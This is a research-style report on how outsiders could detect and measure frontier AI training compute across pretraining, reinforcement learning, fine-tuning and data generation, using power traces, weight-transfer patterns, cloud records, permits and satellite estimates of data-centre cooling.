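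OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and says automation played a smaller part, but does not say how much each investment contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used spare computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw presents the pretraining account as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain. If it is right, both e and C rose.

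The evidence from Anthropic points more towards efficiency. METR also studied that company, with access to internal data, and estimated that its models' capabilities were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3. As the Spanish technology site Xataka reported in *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its researchers subjectively estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in development. This assessment covers the models' overall capabilities, not pretraining alone.

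Anthropic has also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That upper limit is only about 2.6 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each delivering 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could complete a run of that size in 116 days. A few of the Claude models may have been much larger, but the disclosure shows that a developer can release highly capable models without a run on 100,000 chips.

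### Why pretraining loss does not settle RL's share

RL does not enter into these measurements at all. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compares loss with a capability index that combines results from many tests. IT之家 lists some of the figures from his comparison:

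| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored lower than both reasoning models, o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a similar pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

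We can't tell from these scores how much compute RL used either. Epoch AI's estimate for o1 suggests that a little extra compute produced a large gain. Another model might have made the same gain through a much longer RL run, and the loss would be unchanged in both cases.

Kaplan's comparison matters for monitoring because OpenAI proposes that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. GPT-4.5 would have reached such a limit before the more capable o3. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL instead. That would move compute into a phase that is harder for outsiders to observe.

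### What frontier companies do not publish

No leading AI company has published a table like Olmo 3's, with GPU-hours, energy and power per chip for each phase of a final run. Without one, outsiders cannot check whether RL at the frontier takes a tenth of the chip time or more than half. They also cannot tell whether chips at that scale draw 600 watts while generating rollouts, or how long the trainer's chips sit idle.

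Companies have become more open about other measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, and Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's post gives no FLOP or GPU-hours for any model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. But Xataka reports that Anthropic redacted a closely related part of METR's assessment, the breakdown of Anthropic's progress into compute, data and algorithms.

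Even the dates of pretraining runs are hard to check. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved the start of its next run from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical commentary, objects that the original date, the new date and the reasons for the delay all come from Anthropic's own documents. An outsider would need independent evidence that the run had not already begun.

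## What does reinforcement learning look like from outside?

From outside, most of an RL run looks like a busy chatbot service, and only the trainer does work that resembles pretraining. The clearest difference from a chatbot service is that the trainer produces a new version of the model with every update, which the generator has to load.

### One update, step by step

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides an RL update into four stages: generating rollouts, scoring them, adjusting the weights and sending the new weights to the generator, which uses them for the next batch of prompts.

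To adjust the weights, the trainer has to work out which answers to make more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward, or score, for answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result, Aᵢ, sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times, and the 4 correct answers score 1 while the other 12 score 0. Then each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every value is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, although the chips did all the work of generating it.

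An update therefore takes a lot of generated text. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical batch for a 32-billion-parameter model at about 8,000 answers. Rollouts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens. A batch of 8,000 answers of that length would contain about 80 million tokens, ten times as many as a batch in Olmo 3's pretraining.

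*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes this heavy use of compute to how little information RL provides per token. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so a 10,000-token answer supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining supplies about 3 bits per token for most of a run. According to the essay, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and developers can raise the limit for RL by scoring partial success.

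### Why generation resembles serving users

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). An RL generator does the same with a training problem. According to Gholipour and colleagues, developers often use the same software for both jobs.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StreamRL*, explain why memory speed limits generation while arithmetic speed limits training. To generate each token, the chip reads all the model's weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with each. In training, it processes all the tokens of an answer together, so it does much more arithmetic for each weight it reads.

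Their figures for two Nvidia chips show the size of the gap. The H800 can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 295 operations for each byte read. A weight usually takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, so the chip would have to work on about 295 answers at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck. For the H20, which has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed but faster memory, the number is 37. Long answers make memory even more of a constraint, because the chip also has to read stored results for all the earlier tokens.

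### How much time generation takes

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training system called RhymeRL, reports larger shares for generation than Gholipour and colleagues measured. All the figures below are for systems in which training waits for generation to finish.

| Measurement | Setup | Rollout's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, 16 Ascend 910B chips, first 60 steps | 49% |
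| Gholipour and colleagues | same, with longer answers | 58% |
| Cheng and colleagues | typical production training tasks | 70–80% |
| He and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter code model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter mathematics model, same limit | 91% |
| He and colleagues | limit of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Much of the spread probably comes from answer length. Gholipour et al. took their prompt and answer lengths from a week of real traffic on a Microsoft Azure service, where answers tend to be shorter than in reasoning training. He et al. saw the average answer grow from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps of one run. Generation's share of the time is therefore likely to rise as a reasoning model trains, and a measurement of the first 60 steps may understate its share over the whole run.

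Developers can give the trainer its own chips and run it in parallel with the generator, but the trainer still has to wait when generation is slow. Olmo 3's trainer ran this way and was idle about 75% of the time. Morrison and colleagues note that adding generator chips did not fully solve the problem, because a few very long answers delayed the rest.

### Three ways to arrange the chips

How closely reinforcement learning resembles pretraining depends on how developers divide the chips between generation and training. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a study from Nvidia, compares three arrangements.

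In a colocated system, generation and training take turns on the same chips. Every chip takes part in the training stage, so the whole cluster needs fast links and has to work in step, as in pretraining. A cycle of generation and training usually takes minutes, compared with seconds for a pretraining step. Activity within the cycle is uneven because training cannot begin until the longest answer is complete. When He and colleagues monitored 64 chips, they found that the first to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage. An observer would see activity start high, fall as answers finished and rise again when training began. Cycles would also tend to lengthen as the answers grew longer.

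The second arrangement gives each job its own pool of chips but keeps the two in step. The trainer waits for a complete batch of answers, and the generator waits for new weights. Only the trainer's chips have to work closely together. The generator consists of small groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestrRL*, recorded traffic on a system of 72 H800 chips. The generator used 40 of them in groups of eight, with almost no communication between groups. Because the pools wait for each other, each alternates clearly between busy and idle. The site's total is harder to interpret, because one pool is busy while the other is idle. Both may also stop briefly at the end of each cycle. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a fully synchronous mode in which neither pool computes until the generator has installed the new weights.

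In asynchronous RL, the generator keeps producing answers while the trainer updates the model using earlier ones. Some of those answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so developers usually limit how many updates behind that version can be. Tan and colleagues describe a limit of one update as widely adopted.

How much rhythm remains in the generator depends on how it receives new weights. Sharma and colleagues tested two methods. In the first, the generator finishes all its current answers before loading the weights, so the two pools still synchronize once per update. In the second, it pauses partway through its answers, loads the weights and continues, so generation is interrupted only briefly.

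Other systems have no shared pause. *Laminar* (2025) keeps new weights in the ordinary memory of the generator's machines, so that each group of chips can load them when it is ready. The trainer's chips still have to combine their gradients for every update. But if the trainer often runs out of answers, as Olmo 3's did, it works in bursts whose timing depends on when enough answers arrive.

### Power at each stage

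Sharma and colleagues tested whether developers could save energy by slowing the chips during parts of the cycle. By default, the chips ran near their top clock speed even while waiting for data or for the other pool, which wasted power.

In colocated runs on 32 H100 chips, they trained an open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B on workloads of three sizes. Lowering the chips' clock speed by a third during training, from 1,800 to 1,200 megahertz, cut energy per token by 10 to 16 percentage points. Lowering it by the same amount during generation as well cut energy per token by another 10 to 12 percentage points. Both jobs evidently draw a lot of power, so an observer should not expect a colocated run to alternate between full power and almost none.

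Chips also use a measurable amount of energy while waiting. With separate pools that kept in step, the same model used 8–13% less energy per token when working chips were set to 1,980 megahertz, the normal peak on these H100s. The saving apparently came from slowing the chips while they waited, since the same setting saved nothing in colocated runs. When the chips were also slowed while working, the largest saving was 28% among tests that lost less than 2% of their speed. If developers adopt such controls to cut their electricity bills, the typical power level of each stage will change, and power will drop further during waiting.

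An average can also hide how power draw varies over time. The Olmo 3 trainer averaged 212 watts per chip, for instance, but its chips may have drawn much more while training on rollouts. They were busy a quarter of the time. If they drew 649 watts then, the pretraining average, they would have to draw about 66 watts while idle to average 212. In that case, a meter on the trainer would show short bursts of pretraining-level power with long gaps between them. Morrison and colleagues did not publish the readings over time that could confirm this.

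### Generators in other buildings

Unlike the chips in a pretraining run, the groups of chips in an RL generator do not need to communicate with one another. They receive prompts and new weights and send back finished answers, which are small files. Zhong and colleagues note that the weights only have to travel from one point to another, so a dedicated link between data centres can carry them.

Developers also have practical reasons to split the work. Zhong and colleagues note that companies often have several medium-sized data centres and a mix of chips because of limits on power, cost and policy. Generation suits chips with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed, such as the H20. In their comparison, a machine with H20s cost about 35% as much as one with H800s. They ran the generator on H20s in one data centre and the trainer on H800s in another, and got up to 1.33 times as much training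 for the same money. For a model with 72 billion parameters, sending the weights between the data centres took less than 2% of each cycle.

ByteDance has since tested a similar arrangement. In *TensorHub*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a weight-transfer system that the company uses in production. In one experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 16 chips in one data centre and generated rollouts on 8 chips in another, of a type suited to inference. A full training step took 68 seconds with an older transfer method and 60 seconds with the new one. The test was small, and Ye and colleagues do not say how much of ByteDance's regular RL is split between sites.

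Two other systems spread generation more widely. *AuroraRL* (2026) connects a central trainer to generators in different regions. *RLBoost* (2025) uses rented cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, and each machine fetches the latest weights for itself without delaying the others. ByteDance's production system adds spare chips when rollouts fall behind and loses them when other jobs need them. The number of chips in use can therefore change during an RL run.

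The same chips may alternate between RL and serving users. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) discusses ROSE, a system that uses serving chips as extra capacity for rollouts. An observer could then correctly identify a building as a commercial inference site and still miss its part in training.

An inspector who monitored only the trainer's site could miss most of an RL run. If Olmo 3's generator had run at another site, the trainer's site would have used only 29% of the chip time that Morrison and colleagues recorded for RL, and about 12% of the energy.

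### How concentrated is the footprint?

The trainer and the generator score so differently on the four properties of a concentrated footprint that it makes sense to rate them separately.

| Property | Trainer | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Varies; often the smaller share of chip time | Often the larger share, especially with long answers |
| Concentration in place | High: the chips need fast links | Low: groups of chips can be far apart |
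| Continuity in time | Runs for days or weeks, but may work in bursts | Can run almost without a break, though the number of chips may change |
| Distinctness | Resembles pretraining or fine-tuning | Resembles serving users |

RL runs can be as large as many pretraining runs. Gholipour and colleagues list one system tested on 1,024 H100 chips with a 405-billion-parameter model, and another on 4,096 chips with a 560-billion-parameter model. This size may not help an observer who cannot tell which chips belong to the run. A colocated system is easier to find because all its chips are together and all of them train.

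### Telling RL from a commercial service

The first sign is steady demand around the clock. People use chatbots more at some hours than others, and *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows that an inference site's power use depends on how that traffic moves its chips between prefill, decoding and idling. In RL, the trainer supplies the prompts and can start a new batch at any hour, as soon as the last one ends.

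Steady demand alone is weak evidence of RL. A company may run other inference jobs around the clock, such as generating training data, and a service with users in many time zones may have only a faint daily cycle. If RL runs on chips that a chatbot leaves idle at night, the site's total load may be steady even though it comes from two different jobs.

Power readings over seconds may also help distinguish RL generation from ordinary serving. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a set of recorded power readings, power swings repeatedly between prefill and decoding during steady serving. An RL generator receives many prompts together and then spends a long time decoding, so its power should swing less often and decline gradually as answers finish. This pattern would be clearest in synchronous systems. An asynchronous generator that starts a new answer whenever an old one ends would look more like a service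 with constant demand.

The second sign, regular weight transfers, is more specific. A service normally runs the same version of a model for a long time, while an RL generator needs new weights after every update. Ye and colleagues say this typically happens at intervals of a few minutes to tens of minutes. At one update every ten minutes, a generator would receive 144 versions of the model in a day. An observer would need to see the traffic between the pools. Systems in which each group fetches weights separately would also spread each transfer over a longer period.

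The strongest evidence would be a trainer pool that receives answers from the generator and returns new weights, because serving users does not require chips that calculate gradients. But the trainer might be small, in a different building and active only in bursts, so the inspector would have to find it and then link it to the generator. In a colocated system, the same chips generate answers and train, so the evidence would be gradient calculations that recur regularly on those chips.

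An inspector who could read the prompts could also look for repeated problems, because RL generates many answers to each one. The usual number is 16 in the work of He and colleagues, who say that training typically goes through its set of problems 50–100 times, while Cheng and colleagues say that one or two passes are common. Whatever the number of passes, 16 or so answers to one problem would be unusual in ordinary user traffic. But reading prompts is far more intrusive than reading a power meter, and at a site that also serves the public it could expose users' conversations.

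All these signs depend on the developer not trying to hide the run. They are also inferred from engineering papers about making RL faster or cheaper, which did not test whether an outsider could tell an RL generator from a commercial service.

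## What traces do fine-tuning, experiments and data generation leave?

Fine-tuning, experiments and data generation can together use most of the chip time that goes into a new model, but that time is split across many separate jobs. Some need only one server for a few hours. An observer looking for a single large run would miss most of these jobs.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in an existing model. It performs the same calculations as pretraining, so it takes the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token and needs as much memory per parameter. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup, with 2 for the weight and 14 for the gradient and the update rule's records. A model with 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 70B, therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, while a server of eight H100s has 640. By the same count,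 a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes as far beyond standard commodity hardware.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For one layer of the model,

Y = XW + α(XA)B

where X is the layer's input, Y its output, W the frozen table of weights, A and B the two narrow tables that make up the adapter, and α a constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If the adapter's rank (the width of the narrow tables) is 16, A and B together hold only 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. For Llama 3.1 70B, Zhu and colleagues report that such an adapter adds 0.29% to the parameters and cuts the memory needed to 142 gigabytes, well within one server.

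LoRA saves less computation than memory. Of the 6 FLOP per weight in full fine-tuning, 2 go on working out how the weight itself should change. A frozen weight skips these but still takes part in the forward pass and in carrying the error back to earlier layers, so

C = (4 × P + 6 × P_A) × D

where P_A is the number of adapter parameters and the other symbols are as before. With a small adapter, this is about two-thirds of the cost of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for developers, gives the same figure, 67%.

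The saving shrinks if LoRA needs more steps to reach the same result. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. LoRA took 13% more steps and 85% as much total compute with a larger adapter, and 56% more steps and 95% as much compute with a smaller one. These figures are approximate because each comes from a single run.

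Developers can also use LoRA for RL. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL even with very small adapters. If the trainer sent the generator only the adapter, the regular weight transfers that help to identify an RL run would be much smaller.

### One server for a few hours

Suppose a developer uses LoRA to adapt Llama 3.1 70B to 52,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each and goes through them three times. The job processes about 160 million tokens and takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s, each delivering 300 trillion FLOP per second, would finish in about 5 hours. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took nearly 24,000 times as much compute.

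Fine-tuning can occupy anything from part of one server to hundreds of chips. Morrison and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct variant took 167 GPU-hours, which one eight-chip server could supply in 21 hours. Olmo 3's reasoning models needed much more because they trained on about 22 billion tokens instead of 1.7 billion.

Counting busy servers does not show how many fine-tuning jobs are running, because LoRA adapters that share a base model can train on the same chips at the same time. On a cloud service, those adapters might belong to different customers. Zhu and colleagues note that users often run several LoRA jobs in parallel, to compare settings or to keep models up to date. *LoRAFusion*, a system for training adapters together, was on average 1.47 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training program.

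### A fine-tuning job's power over time

Most of the recordings in *LLM-PowerTrace*, the set of power readings released in October 2026, are of fine-tuning. The set has 1,788 fine-tuning runs, on models with 0.27 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each run in the main collection used four identical chips in one server, with each chip's power logged about every tenth of a second.

Each run began with two flat stretches of power, first while the program started and then while it prepared the chips. Training then produced a repeating pattern. By default, each weight update combined the gradients from four small batches, and for each batch the forward pass produced a short burst of high power and the backward pass a longer, more uneven one. When the job saved a checkpoint, by default every four updates, the chips largely stopped computing and their power dropped almost to idle. Jobs that save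 less often would show fewer of these drops.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA did not differ clearly in power level, and they took similar time per update. In the example traces, full fine-tuning paused for longer at checkpoints, presumably because it had more to save. QLoRA, a variant that compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, needed less memory but ran more slowly and used more energy. The chips' power rose and fell together when each chip held a copy of the model, but peaked in turn when each held different layers.

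Several of these features also appear when a model serves users. The 405 serving runs start with the same two flat stretches and can settle into a regular cycle as new requests replace finished ones. Power also falls to the idle level, as it does at a checkpoint, when demand is bursty but not when it is constant. Under bursty demand, one pair of H200 chips kept switching between about 280 and 1,100 watts. Drops in power are therefore weak evidence of checkpoints unless the drops come at regular intervals.

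Energy gives a better indication of how much a job has computed. For QLoRA on H200 chips, the energy of one update closely followed a straight line:

E = 2,176 + 4.52 × F

where E is the energy in joules and F the computation in trillions of FLOP. The line accounted for 99.2% of the variation, leaving out checkpoints. An inspector who knew the hardware and settings could use such a formula to estimate a job's FLOP from its energy, but would need new constants for other chips and methods.

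The dataset does not yet include whole-site readings or jobs that span several servers. At a site running many unrelated jobs, the rises and drops would rarely coincide, so a meter at the site boundary would show little of the pattern that is clear on a single server. If n similar jobs vary independently, the variation in their total, as a fraction of its average, is proportional to 1/√n, so it would be a tenth as large for a hundred jobs as for one.

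### Inference that feeds training

Fine-tuning requires examples, and developers often use synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a large set of prompts, and another model (the student) trains on the answers. The teacher runs inference, and the student's training looks like any other fine-tuning. Nothing in the power use or computation of either job links it to the other.

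Training and data generation can also happen far apart. The Olmo 3 developers trained on H100s in Texas but generated data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD MI250X chips. They used Frontier to write examples for fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and to find and discard RL problems that the model already solved too often.

Morrison and colleagues put data generation at about 4.9 million GPU-hours, more than three times as many as all the final training runs. Energy is a fairer comparison, because the GPU-hours count each MI250X as two chips, which average 200 watts each, while an H100 averages about 600. With the same allowance for the rest of the data centre, data generation used about 2.03 gigawatt-hours and the final runs used 1.95. An observer who monitored only the Texas cluster would have missed the data generation.

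Sometimes the teacher model belongs to another company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, cites Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. In such cases, the teacher runs on the chips that serve its owner's customers, and the student's developer needs no chips to generate the data. The teacher's owner is in the best position to notice the extraction, since it can see each account's requests.

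### Most of the chip time goes to development

Morrison and colleagues counted development compute (experiments, failed runs and tests) for the whole Olmo 3 family, including both model sizes and both variants.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
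| Preference optimisation | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| RL trainer | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% |
| RL generator | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% |

Pretraining took 86% of the chip time in the reasoning model's final run, but its share is much smaller when experiments are included. The final pretraining runs used 1,284,762 of 8,335,040 GPU-hours (15.4%), and the larger model's run alone used 12.6%. Experiments with mid-training and data mixes used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as final pretraining. None of these figures includes the data generation on Frontier.

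Development took only about half the compute in an earlier project that focused on pretraining, run by some of the same researchers. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra stages, each of which involves its own choices to test. They expect development's share to keep growing, especially if AI systems themselves start to run experiments on training methods.

Some development jobs are large. A failed pretraining run, for example, looks like a successful one until it stops. Morrison and colleagues do not report the size of individual jobs, but if the average job had used 64 chips for a day, there would have been about 4,500 development jobs.

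### Final runs at commercial companies

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at three companies, measuring compute in money instead of GPU-hours. They compared each company's spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
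| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The matching figure for Olmo 3 is 17.8% of GPU-hours, because Denain and Wu include post-training in their final runs.

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Neither disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the FLOP:

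cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The estimates assume a price of $1.50 to $3 and a utilisation (the fraction of peak speed achieved) of 15–35% in pretraining and fine-tuning, and less in RL. The result depends heavily on one model, MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost is about 40% of the company's final-run spending but ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

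The OpenAI figure is based on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of that year. Epoch AI based its cost estimate for GPT-4.5, one of the largest runs in the total, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At the same range of prices, the run would cost about $130 million if all the inputs were at their low ends and $1.2 billion if all were at their high ends, although neither extreme is likely. Final runs would still account for less than half of the $5 billion.

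OpenAI's split may have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives more recent but less detailed figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and paying customers at most 27%. Anthropic does not disclose how much of the larger share went to final runs.

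### Spending is not FLOP

A dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run. Denain and Wu explain that chips stand idle between experiments, while jobs fail or while researchers look for errors, whereas developers tune final runs to keep the chips busy. The final runs' share of FLOP is therefore likely to be higher than their share of spending. If all chips cost the same per hour and have the same peak speed,

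s_F = (s × u_f) / (s × u_f + (1 − s) × u_d)

where s is the final runs' share of spending, s_F their share of FLOP, u_f the utilisation in final runs and u_d the utilisation in everything else. If final runs achieve twice the utilisation of other work, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending becomes 17.5% of FLOP, and Olmo 3's 17.8% of GPU-hours becomes 30%. Final runs would account for most of OpenAI's research FLOP only if their utilisation were more than nine times as high.

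Denain and Wu are right that low utilisation would make development's share smaller in FLOP, because chips that perform fewer operations per hour contribute less to a total measured in operations. Morrison and colleagues conclude instead that low utilisation would make that share even larger.

### Who can see the small jobs?

A monitor that detected only Olmo 3's largest run would have seen about an eighth of the project's GPU-hours. That may be enough to learn which large models exist, since every new base model needs a final pretraining run. It is less useful for judging how fast a developer is progressing, because developers learn which methods work from experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which methods work could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

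Small jobs are easier to detect together than one at a time. They add to the chips a company buys or rents, the electricity it uses and the bills it pays. Both the Olmo and the Epoch AI figures come from adding up such records. A total does not show how the company divided its chips between experiments, final runs and customers. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the division may change from day to day.

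The company that hosts the jobs can see more. A cloud provider knows which customer used how many chips and for how long, so it can add up hundreds of jobs that would look unremarkable one by one. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, it also runs the training software and knows which model each job starts from. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax does all its research on rented cloud computers, and Z.ai appears to rent most of what it uses. But large developers often use several hosts. Anthropic has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, so an inspector would have to combine their records to see all its development compute. If a developer owns its data centres, only the developer has these records.

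## What can be seen before a run starts?

Every phase of training needs chips that someone has bought, housed and connected to power. Preparing a large site usually leaves traces more than a year before the first job runs. Outsiders can use these traces to estimate where the site is, when it will open and roughly how much computing it can do. They can rarely tell which phase it will run, because the same site can be used for pretraining one month and for RL or answering users' questions the next.

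### From order to operation

Large AI sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The steps overlap, and different parties hold the records for them.

| Trace | Who holds the record | When it appears | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and buildings | Anyone with satellite images | One to three years or more before operation | Good for dates and floor area, poor for power |
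| Building and air-quality permits | Local authorities | Often before the equipment arrives | Lists planned equipment, but plans change |
| Grid connection or on-site turbines | Utilities, grid operators, permit offices | Before or during construction | Gives the most power the site could take |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone with sharp satellite images | Usually months before operation | Gives power to within a factor of 1.4, about 80% of the time |
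| Chips and network equipment | Seller, buyer, sometimes customs | Delivery often comes only weeks or months before operation | Exact in the companies' books, rough for outsiders |
| Commissioning | The operator; satellites show indirect signs | When the site starts up | Gives the start date to within weeks or months |

Land clearing can be seen early because free, low-resolution satellite images come out about every three days, clouds permitting. In the US, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the paperwork gives their number and power. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks these sites, warns that the largest data centres increasingly have much less backup power than their peak load. Construction schedules also slip, as in January 2025, when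 Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

Grid operators have records of a site's power supply, and substations are visible from above. Gas turbines on or near the site also need an air permit, which may come from another state. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom* that xAI first powered its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee with turbines across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A search of Tennessee's permits alone would have missed them.

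Chips tend to arrive late in a data center's construction. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. News of an order can come earlier. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site it is still building in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how fast Huawei can make them.

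Customs records are more useful for locating chips by country than by site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from them that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. But the two countries in a trade sometimes record different amounts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed) were smuggled into China through 2025. The difference would fill 13 sites of 100,000 H100s.

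Wasil and colleagues proposed watching for imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. With errors this large, that method could miss several big sites.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's open database, first published as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, covers 96 AI sites. Epoch estimates that it covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. SemiAnalysis does similar work privately and sells its satellite-based estimates to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

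Three things together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: rows of backup generators, a substation, and cooling units on the roof or around the walls. The cooling units also give the best clue to size, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI calculates

P_IT = n × q / k

P_site = P_IT × PUE_peak

where P_IT is the power of the computing equipment, n the number of cooling units, q the heat each unit can remove, and k an allowance for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. PUE_peak is the site's power usage effectiveness at full capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

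The value of q comes from visible features, such as the number and width of the fans, which Epoch AI has matched to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling for this building. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

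Few cases match that well. Judging by product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same cases. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

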